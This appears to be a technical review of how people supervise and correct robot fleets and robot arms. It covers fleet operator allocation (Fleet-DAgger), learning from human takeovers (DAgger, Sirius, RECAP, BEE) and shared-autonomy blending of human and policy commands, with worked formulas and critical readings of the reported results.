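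Experiments have also found that one operator can usefully control far fewer robots than an optimistic formula might predict. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, though Olsen and Wood expected the number to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

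Designers still use fan-out to choose a starting fleet size. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, reports about 263 s between the interactions each drone required. Taking manual control occupied a pilot for 38 s, including 5 s to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could serve about seven drones. Some interactions were of other kinds, and the study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

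Figures from a single robot can look far more encouraging. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot arm learning to handle test tubes needed 42 s of intervention in 1,365 s of operation. At that rate, ten arms would occupy one operator 31% of the time, or only 8.5% on the least demanding task. The paper notes that these averages do not cap how many alerts could arrive at once or how long an arm might wait for help, and that nobody has tested the ten-robot setup.

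Operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence of this in simulation when they studied several operators who shared a group of robots.

### A hundred robots and ten supervisors

The Berkeley group behind ThriftyDAgger extended the problem to several operators. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, point out that even a small fleet can be hard for one person to monitor and control, which is a difficulty for any method that learns from an operator watching four robots. Their software calculates priorities from the robots' own signals, so it needs no record of an operator's choices. At every time step, it does the following:

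1. It gives each robot a priority, which may be zero.
2. It keeps an operator with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if the robot still has high priority.
3. It sends each free operator to the unassisted robot with the highest priority.
4. It leaves robots with zero priority alone, even if an operator is idle.

This scheme can use different priority rules. The researchers' rule, C.U.R., gives top priority to robots that have stopped and need a physical reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, then to robots at risk of failing. Early in training it gives no priority to resets, because a reset robot would soon fail again and operators' time is better used teaching the policy.

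To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues defined a measure called return on human effort:

Return = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

M is the number of humans, N the number of robots, R the total reward the fleet earns, and H the total time humans spend helping. The 1 only prevents division by zero. Without it, the measure is the reward per robot divided by the helping time per human. If 100 robots complete 800 tasks and ten people spend a total of 400 units of time helping, each robot has completed 8 tasks on average, each person has spent an average of 40 units, and the return is about 0.2.

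The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors on three tasks. The fleet completed more tasks with C.U.R. than with the other rules throughout training, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher.

The advantage was less consistent once the teaching stopped. The researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with people providing only resets, and counted the tasks completed:

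| Priority rule during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Handling a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty, then resets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

On average, the random rule used about as much human time as C.U.R., and it produced a similar policy for two-legged walking and a better one for handling the cube. The robots dropped the cube often, so supervisors under C.U.R. probably spent much of their time on resets, which provide no actions to learn from. Together with the flat result in the user study by Swamy and colleagues, this suggests that sending operators to the robots that most need help improves a fleet's current performance more reliably than it improves the policy.

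The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. With one supervisor, robots in the walking tasks failed faster than they could be reset. Ten supervisors gave the best return on human effort, and going from 25 to 50 made almost no difference. Setting the minimum takeover time very short lowered the return because supervisors left too early, and setting it very long lowered the return because they stayed when they were no longer needed.

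These supervisors were programs that understood every scene instantly and moved between robots without delay. The experiments therefore left out the loss of situational awareness, which Cummings and Mitchell identified as the main source of delay. In a physical test, two of the researchers supervised four arms pushing blocks, and C.U.R. only narrowly beat the alternatives. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a less useful signal with human teachers. If a person pushes a block sometimes from the left and sometimes from above, and both work, the policy will be uncertain even when it needs no help.

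C.U.R. also doesn't account for how long help will take. Suppose robot A loses 2 points for every second it waits and needs 10 s of help, while robot B loses 3 points per second and needs 60 s. Helping B first loses 120 points while A waits, but helping A first loses only 30 while B waits. Smith's rule, a scheduling result from 1956, ranks jobs by the points lost per second of delay divided by the time the job takes, which puts A first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses the special case in which every question takes equally long to answer, so the ranking depends only on the points lost per second.

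The same paper describes a more ambitious approach by Dahiya and others (2022), who treated the allocation of operators as a "restless bandit" problem. In such a problem, each robot's state keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. Under certain conditions, a good strategy is to calculate an index for each robot and help those with the highest. The index can account for what will happen to a robot if it has to wait, which a ranking based only on present trouble may leave out.

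### Fleets of real robot arms

Recent fleets of real robot arms have used simpler arrangements. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a failure detector adds each request for help to a queue, and the earliest request goes to an idle operator. The detector sometimes raises a false alarm when a robot is merely slow to grasp something, which can delay help for a robot later in the queue that has actually failed.

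One team ran three towel-folding robots at once and collected more than twice as much human intervention data as with one robot in the same time. The team treats a busier operator as a sign of efficiency because every correction is useful for training. In a delivery fleet, the operator's extra work would be a drawback.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robot arms doing laboratory tasks such as moving test tubes. One walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and uses a small wireless keyboard to mark any robot that needs a takeover. The other stays seated in a virtual-reality headset and does all the teleoperation. The person who notices trouble therefore already understands the scene, and the skilled teleoperator, whose training can take months, never has to walk between robots.

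The software also learns from the floor operator's decisions when to request a takeover. It labels the moments when the operator asked for a takeover as positive examples and samples from normal operation as negative ones. This resembles the yes-or-no labelling that did badly in the simulation by Swamy and colleagues, but here the operator can mark several robots in quick succession, so marking one doesn't mean rejecting the other eleven. A robot that fails while the operator is busy resetting another could still get the wrong label.

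After one or two rounds of training, the arms succeeded in 80–95% of attempts, depending on the task, so two people can run twelve arms in a laboratory. Six robots per person may still be too many or too few, because Zhai and colleagues' controlled experiment tested a method for selecting training data and didn't compare different numbers of people or robots. A laboratory arm can also wait until someone is free, which is much harder for a robotaxi stopped in traffic.

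Larger fleets exist, but one can infer little about fan-out from their size without knowing what the people do. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95% for 16 two-armed robots that shared their own experience and human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots whose operators reset the scenes and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, while the robots themselves generated the actions used for training.

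## Robots that learn from being corrected

A human takeover rescues the robot and also leaves a record of a situation the policy handled badly and how a competent person responded. Engineers can train the next version of the policy on that record, whether the person was a researcher in a laboratory or an employee using a headset to guide a robot in a shop.

### How small errors grow

A policy trained by imitation learning has data only from the states its demonstrator visited, and a skilled demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an arm learns from error-free demonstrations to push a gear onto a shaft, then grips the gear a few millimetres off centre. No demonstration shows a gear held like that, so the arm's next action is partly a guess. A bad guess takes the arm even further from the states in its data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

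Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem in 2011, in the paper that introduced DAgger. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the robot is in familiar states, and T the number of steps in the task. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on:

Expected bad steps ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

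If ε is 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps on average and a task of 200 steps has about 20. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the damage. (The formula overcounts a little, because an attempt can go wrong for the first time only once. The exact figures are 4.9 and 18.8.)

Now suppose that the policy knows how to recover, so that a mistake costs at most u steps before the robot is back on track:

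Expected bad steps ≤ ε × T × u

When u is 5, the 100-step task has at most 0.5 bad steps on average, and the 200-step task has at most 1. This maximum now grows in proportion to the length of the task.

DAgger teaches recovery by collecting data where the robot goes wrong:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those states.
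3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat.

The linear bound applies only to the best policy in the sequence. Here ε is the rate of mistakes in the states that the robot itself reaches, which is small only if some policy of the chosen kind can match the expert's answers. The factor u is small only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If the arm knocks the gear off the table, the robot can't complete the rest of the task, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length.

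DAgger is also awkward for the expert, who has to be available throughout and give the right command for each recorded state without controlling the robot. Most people find it far easier to steer an arm out of trouble than to say which joystick position would be right for a still picture. In 2019 Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which avoids this by letting the expert decide when to take over and training the policy on what the expert does while in control. Later work on robot arms mostly builds on this version. It is weaker than DAgger in theory, though, because small errors that the expert lets pass are never corrected.

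### Sirius and the four kinds of data

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built Sirius, a system based on this kind of supervision, and described it in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023). They wanted a robot that could do useful work from the start, with a person guaranteeing the result, and that would need the person less over time.

In the experiments for *Robot Learning on the Job*, a person watched a robot arm through every attempt. According to the appendix to the 2022 preprint, the operator took over by pressing a button and then moving a SpaceMouse, a knob that responds to pushes and twists in any direction, and returned control by no longer moving it. The first policy learned from 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task. After that, the robot used the latest finished policy while a new one trained on everything recorded so far. Each of the three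 rounds ended when the operator had taken a third as many actions during takeovers as there were in the original demonstrations.

The record of a working robot is a mixture. Most of it is the robot's own routine behaviour, with a few human corrections and also the mistakes that prompted them. Plain imitation learning would copy all of this equally. Sirius sorts the actions into four classes and gives each class a weight:

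Weight = share wanted in training / share in the record

The researchers fixed the wanted shares by rule. Takeovers make up half of the training data, demonstrations keep their natural share, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover get nothing, and the robot's other actions fill whatever is left. With invented shares for the record, the weights come out like this:

| Kind of action | Share of the record | Share in training | Weight |
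|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Last 15 robot actions before a takeover | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 60% | 26% | 0.43 |

Each action from a takeover therefore counts about 14 times as much as an ordinary robot action. The reasoning is that takeovers happen in the states where the policy lacks good data, and that they show the robot how to recover.

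The moments just before a takeover get zero weight because people don't react instantly. The operator in these experiments took about 2 s, or roughly 15 robot actions, to respond to a mistake, so those moments mostly show the behavior that prompted the takeover. A policy that imitated them would learn to make the mistake and then correct it. The operator never has to label anything as bad, since the timing of the takeover shows which moments to exclude.

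Sirius keeps the robot's other actions because they stabilize training. Without them, the method would reduce to HG-DAgger, which the researchers say performed worse in several earlier studies.

### What Sirius achieved

The team tested Sirius on four tasks that need precise contact. In simulation, the arm fitted a square nut over a column and, in a harder task, inserted a hook into a tiny hole and hung a wrench on the hook. A real arm pushed two gears onto their shafts in one task and packed a coffee pod into a drawer in the other.

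The main comparison was with Intervention Weighted Regression, an earlier method that also raises the share of takeovers in the training data to half but treats all the other data alike, including the mistakes before each takeover. The other two methods, plain imitation learning and a form of reinforcement learning, learned from the data that Sirius had collected. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards for good outcomes instead of copying actions.

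After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate without human help on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The simulated result is more reliable because it averages three training runs, with 100 test attempts for each saved policy. On the real arm, each method had one training run and 32 test attempts, so a lucky run could account for part of the larger gap. With a person standing by, the human and robot together always completed the task.

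In tests on the first round of simulated data, performance dropped when the researchers removed the weighting scheme's special treatment of any one class. It also dropped when they set the share for takeovers above or below half. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves the policy with little variety to learn from.

The researchers also tested which data is worth keeping. By the third round, they had recorded more than 3,000 attempts at the nut task and more than 1,600 at the hook task. They capped the record at 500 attempts and compared five rules for choosing which to discard, such as the oldest or a random selection. Only one rule did as well as keeping everything. It discarded the attempts in which the human had intervened least, which had taught the policy little, and training then reached a 90% success rate about twice as fast.

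The human's share of actions fell over the rounds on all four tasks, and it fell further than with the rival method. On the nut task, takeovers became rarer and shorter. This measure doesn't count the effort of watching the robot, which the operator still had to do all the time. An operator who had only come to trust the robot more would also intervene less, so the robot's success rates without help are better evidence that its policy improved.

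Watching also becomes less productive as the policy improves. If takeovers fall from 30% of the robot's actions to 5%, a person has to watch six times as many actions to collect the same number of corrections. A robot that can ask for help, like the one in ThriftyDAgger, would remove much of the need to watch, and Liu and colleagues name automatic error detection as the next step.

Two years later, Yu and colleagues compared Sirius with their own system, ARMADA. Over two stages of retraining, the human's share fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. The comparison somewhat favors ARMADA because its human share had more room to fall. ARMADA rewinds the robot's movements before a takeover, so it needed more help than Sirius at the start.

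### Twelve teachers instead of one

In the original experiments, a single operator made all the corrections on each task. An extended version of *Robot Learning on the Job* adds a study of 12 students, only four of whom had teleoperated a robot before. After about ten minutes of practice, each student gave 50 demonstrations of the simulated nut task and then supervised 150 attempts. The researchers trained separate policies on each person's data.

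| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success after one person's demonstrations | 14.0% | 42.9% |
| Success after adding that person's supervised attempts | 44.8% | 72.7% |
| Share of actions performed by the human | 19% | 57% |
| Takeovers per attempt | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Length of a takeover, in actions | 7 | 24 |

The worst policy trained with corrections did slightly better than the best one trained on demonstrations alone. Some of that advantage comes from having four times as many attempts to learn from, and the study didn't test a policy trained on 150 extra demonstrations instead. Still, it is encouraging that people with so little practice could teach the robot anything useful by intervening.

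Results after correction varied by as much as 28 percentage points depending on who the teacher was. A mixture of everyone's data produced a worse policy than the same amount of data from the most successful third of the group, though no worse than data from the least successful third. A company with twelve operators might therefore do better to train on data from its best four, at least until it needs more than they can supply. Sirius beat both Intervention Weighted Regression and plain imitation on the pooled data, so its weights weren't just tuned to one person.

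### Corrections for large policies

Sirius trained small networks for one task at a time. From 2025, developers applied the same idea to vision-language-action models, which can already do many tasks to some degree and mostly need to become faster and more reliable. They also combined corrections with reinforcement learning, since a policy that only copies people can't be expected to outperform them.

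Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence did this with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over when something goes wrong. A second network then learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done, with a heavy penalty for attempts that will fail. The software uses those predictions to judge stretches of behaviour:

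Advantage = steps expected to remain before − steps taken − steps expected to remain after

If the network predicts 400 more steps, the robot takes 50, and the network then predicts 320, the advantage is +30 because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If the network instead predicts 380, the advantage is −30. During training, the policy receives each action with a label that shows whether the action's advantage was above a threshold for that task. When the robot is in use, the software gives the policy the positive label to prompt it for the better kind of action.

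Sirius deletes the robot's mistakes, while RECAP keeps them and labels them as mistakes. RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, regardless of how the second network scores them. The researchers say this is reasonable if the experts' corrections are always good.

Physical Intelligence reported large gains from its own tests. It compared the finished policy with the same model after training on demonstrations of each task, but before practising on the robot. On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the finished policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

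It is harder to say how much of this came from human corrections. The box-folding robot learned from 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds. Its output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot that folded T-shirts and shorts learned only from unaided attempts, and its output still rose by 50%. In another test without corrections, the company trained the robot not to fold a shirt with its collar face down, and the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. These runs show that a robot can improve a lot by practicing with success labels, without anyone taking over, though people still had to supply the labels and reset the scenes.

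Amin and colleagues caution that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts can't keep the quality of their interventions consistent, and that correcting does little for subtler qualities such as speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found, and rely on reinforcement learning for finer improvements. They note that this departs from the theory behind DAgger, in which the expert's answers are enough to train the policy.

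### Learning which corrections to follow closely

In most human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the policy updates while the robot works. HIL-SERL, one widely used system, stores every action in one memory and copies the human's corrections into another. Each training batch normally draws half its data from each memory, so corrections carry far more weight than their share of the recorded actions. The policy also learns from a reward, so it can depart from the human's example where it finds something better.

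Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, refine how much the policy may depart. They work at the robot maker AgiBot and South China University of Technology. Their method leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small extra policy that adjusts its actions. A separate network learns from past takeovers what correction a human would make and how much such corrections vary in each part of the action. Training then penalises the policy when this quantity goes above a fixed limit:

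ρ = (1/D) × Σ [(a_i − h_i) / σ_i]²

- D is the number of values in an action.
- a_i is the policy's choice for value i.
- h_i is the choice the human would probably make.
- σ_i is how much human corrections of that value vary.

Suppose people plugging in a charger always line it up sideways to within 0.5 mm, but approach at heights that vary by 5 mm. A policy that differs from them by 1 mm sideways adds (1 / 0.5)² = 4 to the sum, while the same difference in height adds only (1 / 5)² = 0.04. The policy therefore has to match people's sideways alignment closely but can learn a different height.

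The researchers compared BEE with the uncorrected policy and with two other learning methods, DSRL and RLT. DSRL uses no human corrections, while RLT combines them with the robot's own experience. All three learning methods received the same amount of practice data. Nobody intervened while the researchers tested for success.

| Task | Uncorrected policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Intervention rate in training, RLT | Intervention rate in training, BEE |
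|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth on a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

Both methods that used corrections did much better than DSRL on three of the four tasks. These figures come from BEE's developers, who had an incentive to get the best results from it, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Even with BEE, the human intervened at a rate of 65% on the cloth task, which is closer to teleoperation than to occasional help.

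On the charger task, a policy that succeeded 90% of the time fell to 58% after RLT trained it with corrections, and it needed about three times as much data to climb to 97%. Zhao and colleagues point to a flaw in how RLT stores takeovers. The extra policy normally receives the VLA's proposed action as an input. In the records of takeovers, RLT replaces that proposal with the human's correction, so the policy trains with the correction as an input but later has to act without it. This could plausibly make a robot depend on help it won't have later, though the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the drop.

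### Late, needless and missing corrections

The 15-action window in Sirius fits one operator's reaction time. If another person takes 4 s to respond, the robot makes about 30 bad actions before the takeover, but only the last 15 get zero weight, and the rest go into training as normal behaviour. With a very quick operator, the window also gives zero weight to some good actions, which matters less. Liu and colleagues recognise that the right length depends on the person, and software could estimate it for each operator, but their experiments used a fixed value.

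Needless takeovers do more harm, because every takeover gets the same high weight. If an operator takes over when the arm is merely being slow, Sirius trains the policy on the operator's detour at 6.25 times the normal weight and discards 15 good actions. RECAP has a network that might detect a bad correction, but the rule that corrections are always positive overrides it. The earlier *Q-OIL* experiment, in which many corrections were no better than the robot's own action, suggests that this isn't rare. BEE offers some protection, since corrections that vary from one occasion to the next constrain the policy only loosely, but not if people make the same needless correction every time.

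Corrections also teach the policy mainly about the states in which they occurred. According to *OopsieRecover* (2026), existing methods let a robot generalise only if it has enough corrections in similar states. Its own method is designed to learn from a handful of interventions, so the human also describes the correction in words, for instance after fixing a lid that the robot failed to close. A model trained on images and text then proposes explanations of what the person was trying to achieve. The software turns an explanation that passes its checks into a cost function that steers the robot in later attempts, without retraining the VLA.

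Reliance on rescue is harder to detect, because a rescue hides the failure. Every attempt in the Sirius record succeeded because a person made sure it did. According to Liu and colleagues, this is one reason the competing reinforcement learning method did badly, as it had trouble learning which states were worth being in. Imitation has a related weakness. If the arm always brings the gear in at a bad angle 5 s before the operator takes over to straighten it, the bad approach falls outside the 15-action window. The policy then keeps learning an approach that the operator has to correct.

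RECAP could in principle make the same error. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, its second network may learn that a crooked gear is fairly likely to lead to success, which is true only when the expert is there to help. Unaided attempts counteract this by letting the robot fail, and the box-folding data included plenty of them. Neither team compared policies trained with and without a rescuer on the same number of human actions, which would settle how serious the problem is.

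Meanwhile the simplest safeguard is to test the policy alone, as both teams did.

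## Shared autonomy, where human and robot commands are combined

Shared autonomy mixes the human's commands with the policy's, so the robot may move in a direction that neither commanded. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) describes a simple version for robot arms that run on a VLA. The operator watches the arm and can push a gamepad stick or press keys at any time. The software mixes these commands with the VLA's action, and the VLA has full control when the operator does nothing. The VLA needs no retraining, because the mixing happens after it produces its action.

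### Weighting commands by agreement

The main rule in *SAPS* gives the VLA more weight the more closely its direction agrees with the human's:

a = α × r + (1 − α) × h

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

- a is the movement the arm makes.
- r is the VLA's action and h is the human's command.
- α is the VLA's share of control.
- c is the cosine of the angle between r and h. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

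Suppose the VLA moves the gripper right at 10 cm/s, towards the place where a packet of cream cheese stood in its training data. Someone has moved the packet, so the operator pushes forward at 10 cm/s. Writing each command as (right, forward), r is (10, 0) and h is (0, 10). The software then does the following:

1. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 10 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0.
2. It divides by the product of the two speeds, which gives c = 0 / (10 × 10) = 0.
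3. It calculates the VLA's share: α = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.
4. It mixes the commands: 0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 10) = (5, 5).

The gripper moves diagonally. Zhou and colleagues also tested two simpler rules. Equal blending fixes α at 0.5 whenever the operator gives a command, and takeover sets it to 0. With the VLA still moving at (10, 0), the three rules respond to different pushes like this:

| Operator's push | Angle from the VLA's direction | VLA's share under the agreement rule | Agreement rule | Equal blending | Takeover |
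|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 37° | 99% | (10.0, 0.0) | (9, 3) | (8, 6) |
| (0, 10) | 90° | 50% | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 10) |
| (−6, 8) | 127° | 3% | (−5.6, 7.8) | (2, 4) | (−6, 8) |

The agreement rule gives the operator little control unless their command differs sharply from the VLA's. The VLA's share of control falls from 90% to 10% as the angle between the two commands grows from about 69° to 111°, so the rule works much like a switch. To make the gripper veer by 37°, an operator has to push nearly at right angles to its path.

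The real commands have six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The software handles the gripper separately and closes it if either the operator or the VLA commands it to close. This prevents some dropped objects, but the operator can't release an object while the VLA is still commanding the gripper to close.

### Results against the VLA and the human alone

The largest test used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes the goal of familiar tasks. The VLA was π0.5, an openly released model from Physical Intelligence.

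| Average over ten tasks | VLA alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15.0% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Completion time | 30.7 s | 46.0 s | 13.2 s | 11.1 s | 13.0 s |
| Time steps with human input | 0% | 100% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 30.0% |

(The paper gives 25 attempts per task, but success rates such as 98% on a single task would need at least 50.)

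All three mixtures of VLA and teleoperator commands were faster than either the VLA or the teleoperator alone. The VLA lost time reaching for the wrong place, and the teleoperator had to perform every movement from camera images that gave little sense of depth. With a few corrections, the VLA reached the right object, which it could then grasp by itself.

The paper's abstract claims an improvement in success of "up to 82%" both in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, success rose from 15.0% to 97.4%, about six and a half times, so the 82% is a gain in percentage points. The results on the real robot don't match the claim, either in percentage points or as a relative increase. The agreement rule raised average success from 26.7% to 98.3%, about 72 points, and the gains on single tasks under the two blending rules ranged from 50 to 95 points.

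The hardware test involved 20 attempts at each of three tasks:

| | VLA alone | Teleoperation | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Closing a drawer | 25% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Average share of time steps with human input | 0% | 100% | 56% | 62% |

The case for blending is weaker here. Teleoperation never failed, and blending was significantly faster than teleoperation only on the marker task. The operator could see the real workspace directly, which made full manual control much easier than in the simulator. Blending still reduced how much the operator steered, though the operator gave commands more than half the time.

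Blending also helps less when the VLA is already good. On another benchmark, CALVIN, the robot had to complete chains of five small tasks within a short time limit. The VLA alone finished 19 of 30 chains, and the agreement rule finished 23 with human input in 14% of time steps. A difference of four chains could easily be due to chance. Teleoperation finished none within the limit and 14 when Zhou and colleagues tripled it. With a much weaker policy on single CALVIN tasks, the agreement rule raised success from 45% to 93%, but the human gave commands in about 80% of time steps.

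Only two people operated the robots in these tests, with a single operator for each benchmark. Keeping the same operator makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it is unclear how much the results depend on that person.

### The weighted sum and the wrong goal

The weighted sum is much older than VLAs. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, called it policy blending and wrote it as:

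Robot action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's input, P is the action of the robot's policy, and α is the weight on P, which may change with the situation. The user gets no help if α is always 0, and the robot is fully autonomous if it is always 1. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many earlier methods of assistance differ only in how they set α, including some in which the robot takes over completely at a trigger point.

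They then tested what happens when the robot assists towards the wrong object. Eight students controlled a robot called HERB by moving their own arms in front of a body tracker, and had to reach for the farther of two objects. In half the tasks the policy headed for the correct object. In the others it headed for whichever object was closer to the user's arm, which at first was the wrong one. The robot's confidence in its goal was:

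c = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm to the object the policy has chosen, and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. Confidence rises as the arm gets closer to the chosen object, whether or not the policy has chosen correctly. For example, if D is 50 cm and the arm passes 10 cm from the wrong object on its way to the right one, the robot's confidence in the wrong object is 0.8.

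The researchers compared two ways of turning confidence into α. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but stopped at a maximum that always left the user some control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took full control once confidence passed a minimum.

Tasks took 30 s longer on average when the policy had the wrong goal, and the timid mode was clearly faster in those cases. When the policy had the right goal and the grasp was hard, the aggressive mode was faster for every user. Users mostly preferred the faster mode. On easy tasks with the right goal, they were split because some preferred to stay in control even if it took slightly longer. After seeing the robot make a mistake, users said they didn't trust the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it had the right goal.

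A fixed maximum for α doesn't fully protect the user either. Under equal blending, if the VLA moves right at 10 cm/s and the operator pushes left at 10 cm/s, the commands cancel and the arm stays still. The operator has to push faster than the VLA or find a way around it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can fail when the policy is confidently wrong. They offer the agreement rule and takeover as partial remedies because both shift control to the operator when the operator strongly disagrees with the policy. When the two commands are exactly opposite, the agreement rule leaves the VLA with only 0.2% of the control.

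In *SAPS*, the VLA gets its goal from a written instruction, and the software only compares directions, without estimating what the human is trying to achieve. It therefore can't distinguish an operator who is steering round an obstacle from one who wants a different object.

### Keeping several goals open

A robot that assists a person who hasn't stated a goal has to infer it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the goal as a hidden variable, known to the user but not to the robot, and has the robot keep a probability for each goal on a list. The usual method at the time was to pick the most likely goal and blend the user's commands with assistance towards it.

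It updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(g | inputs) = P(inputs | g) × P(g) / Σ [P(inputs | g′) × P(g′)]

The sum runs over all the goals g′. P(inputs | g) comes from a model of the user in which people usually choose efficient movements towards their goal but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose there are two cups, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right, and each has a 50% probability of being the goal at the start. At a given moment, a user who wants the left cup has a 60% chance of pushing left, and a user who wants the right cup has a 20% chance. One push to the left raises the left cup's probability to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

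The robot then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

Expected cost of a = Σ P(g) × Q(g, a)

Q(g, a) is the cost of reaching goal g if the robot makes movement a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With invented costs in seconds, the choice looks like this:

| Next movement | Cost if the goal is the left cup | Cost if it is the right cup | Expected cost with the left cup at 50% | At 75% | At 90% |
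|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Left | 7 | 12 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Right | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 11.5 |

The robot first moves forward, because that helps whichever cup the user wants, and turns left only after the second push. If it helped only after predicting one goal with confidence, it would give no help at the start. Even a robot that helps early leaves the steering to the user when its hand is directly between two objects and no movement helps with both.

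Javdani and colleagues did not count the robot's own movements as evidence when updating the estimate of the user's goal. Otherwise, if the robot drifted towards the left cup, that movement would raise the estimated probability that the user wanted that cup. The robot would then help more strongly in that direction, which would raise the probability further.

An exact solution would take too much computing, so the calculation assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. A longer treatment, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), notes that this is the best case, so the calculated cost is never higher than the true one. Under this assumption, the robot also has no reason to move just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since users would probably find such probing frustrating.

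In a user study, people grasped objects faster and with less input using the newer method than using the older method of picking one goal. But they tended to prefer the older method, and said they were weighing control against speed. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people usually preferred the faster option.

### Assistance without a list of goals

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the robot's list. If the user wants to push the left cup aside and the list contains only grasps, every update raises the probability of some wrong goal.

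Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a list of possible goals, a model of the user and a model of how the robot moves. Their software learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action, given what the robot senses and what the user is currently commanding. Part of the reward is known in advance, such as a penalty for crashing. The rest comes from the user, who may only indicate at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. The software thus learns what a user's commands tend to mean without explicitly identifying the user's goal.

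The software discards actions whose value, or expected reward, is below a threshold, then picks the remaining one closest to the user's command, even if another has a higher value. Suppose a user landing a spacecraft in a video game fires the left engine, and the software assigns values of 2 to the left engine, 6 to no engine and 9 to the right engine. With a threshold of 5, it fires no engine. The right engine has a higher value but is further from the user's command. The researchers left the user this control because people steer by watching the effects of their own commands, and they steer worse if the machine keeps ignoring those commands.

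Twelve people tried the method in the *Lunar Lander* game and four flew a real quadrotor. Assisted users did better than unassisted users or the software alone. Reddy and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. According to *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), learning of this kind needs a lot of data, and asking a person for feedback after every attempt may be tiring or impossible. Reddy and colleagues had partly addressed this by training the software in simulation before any person used it.

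Software that doesn't use a list of goals can still guess wrong, though the error is harder to see. If it has learned too low a value for the action the user needs, it discards that action. The robot then performs the nearest acceptable action instead, even if the user keeps repeating the command.

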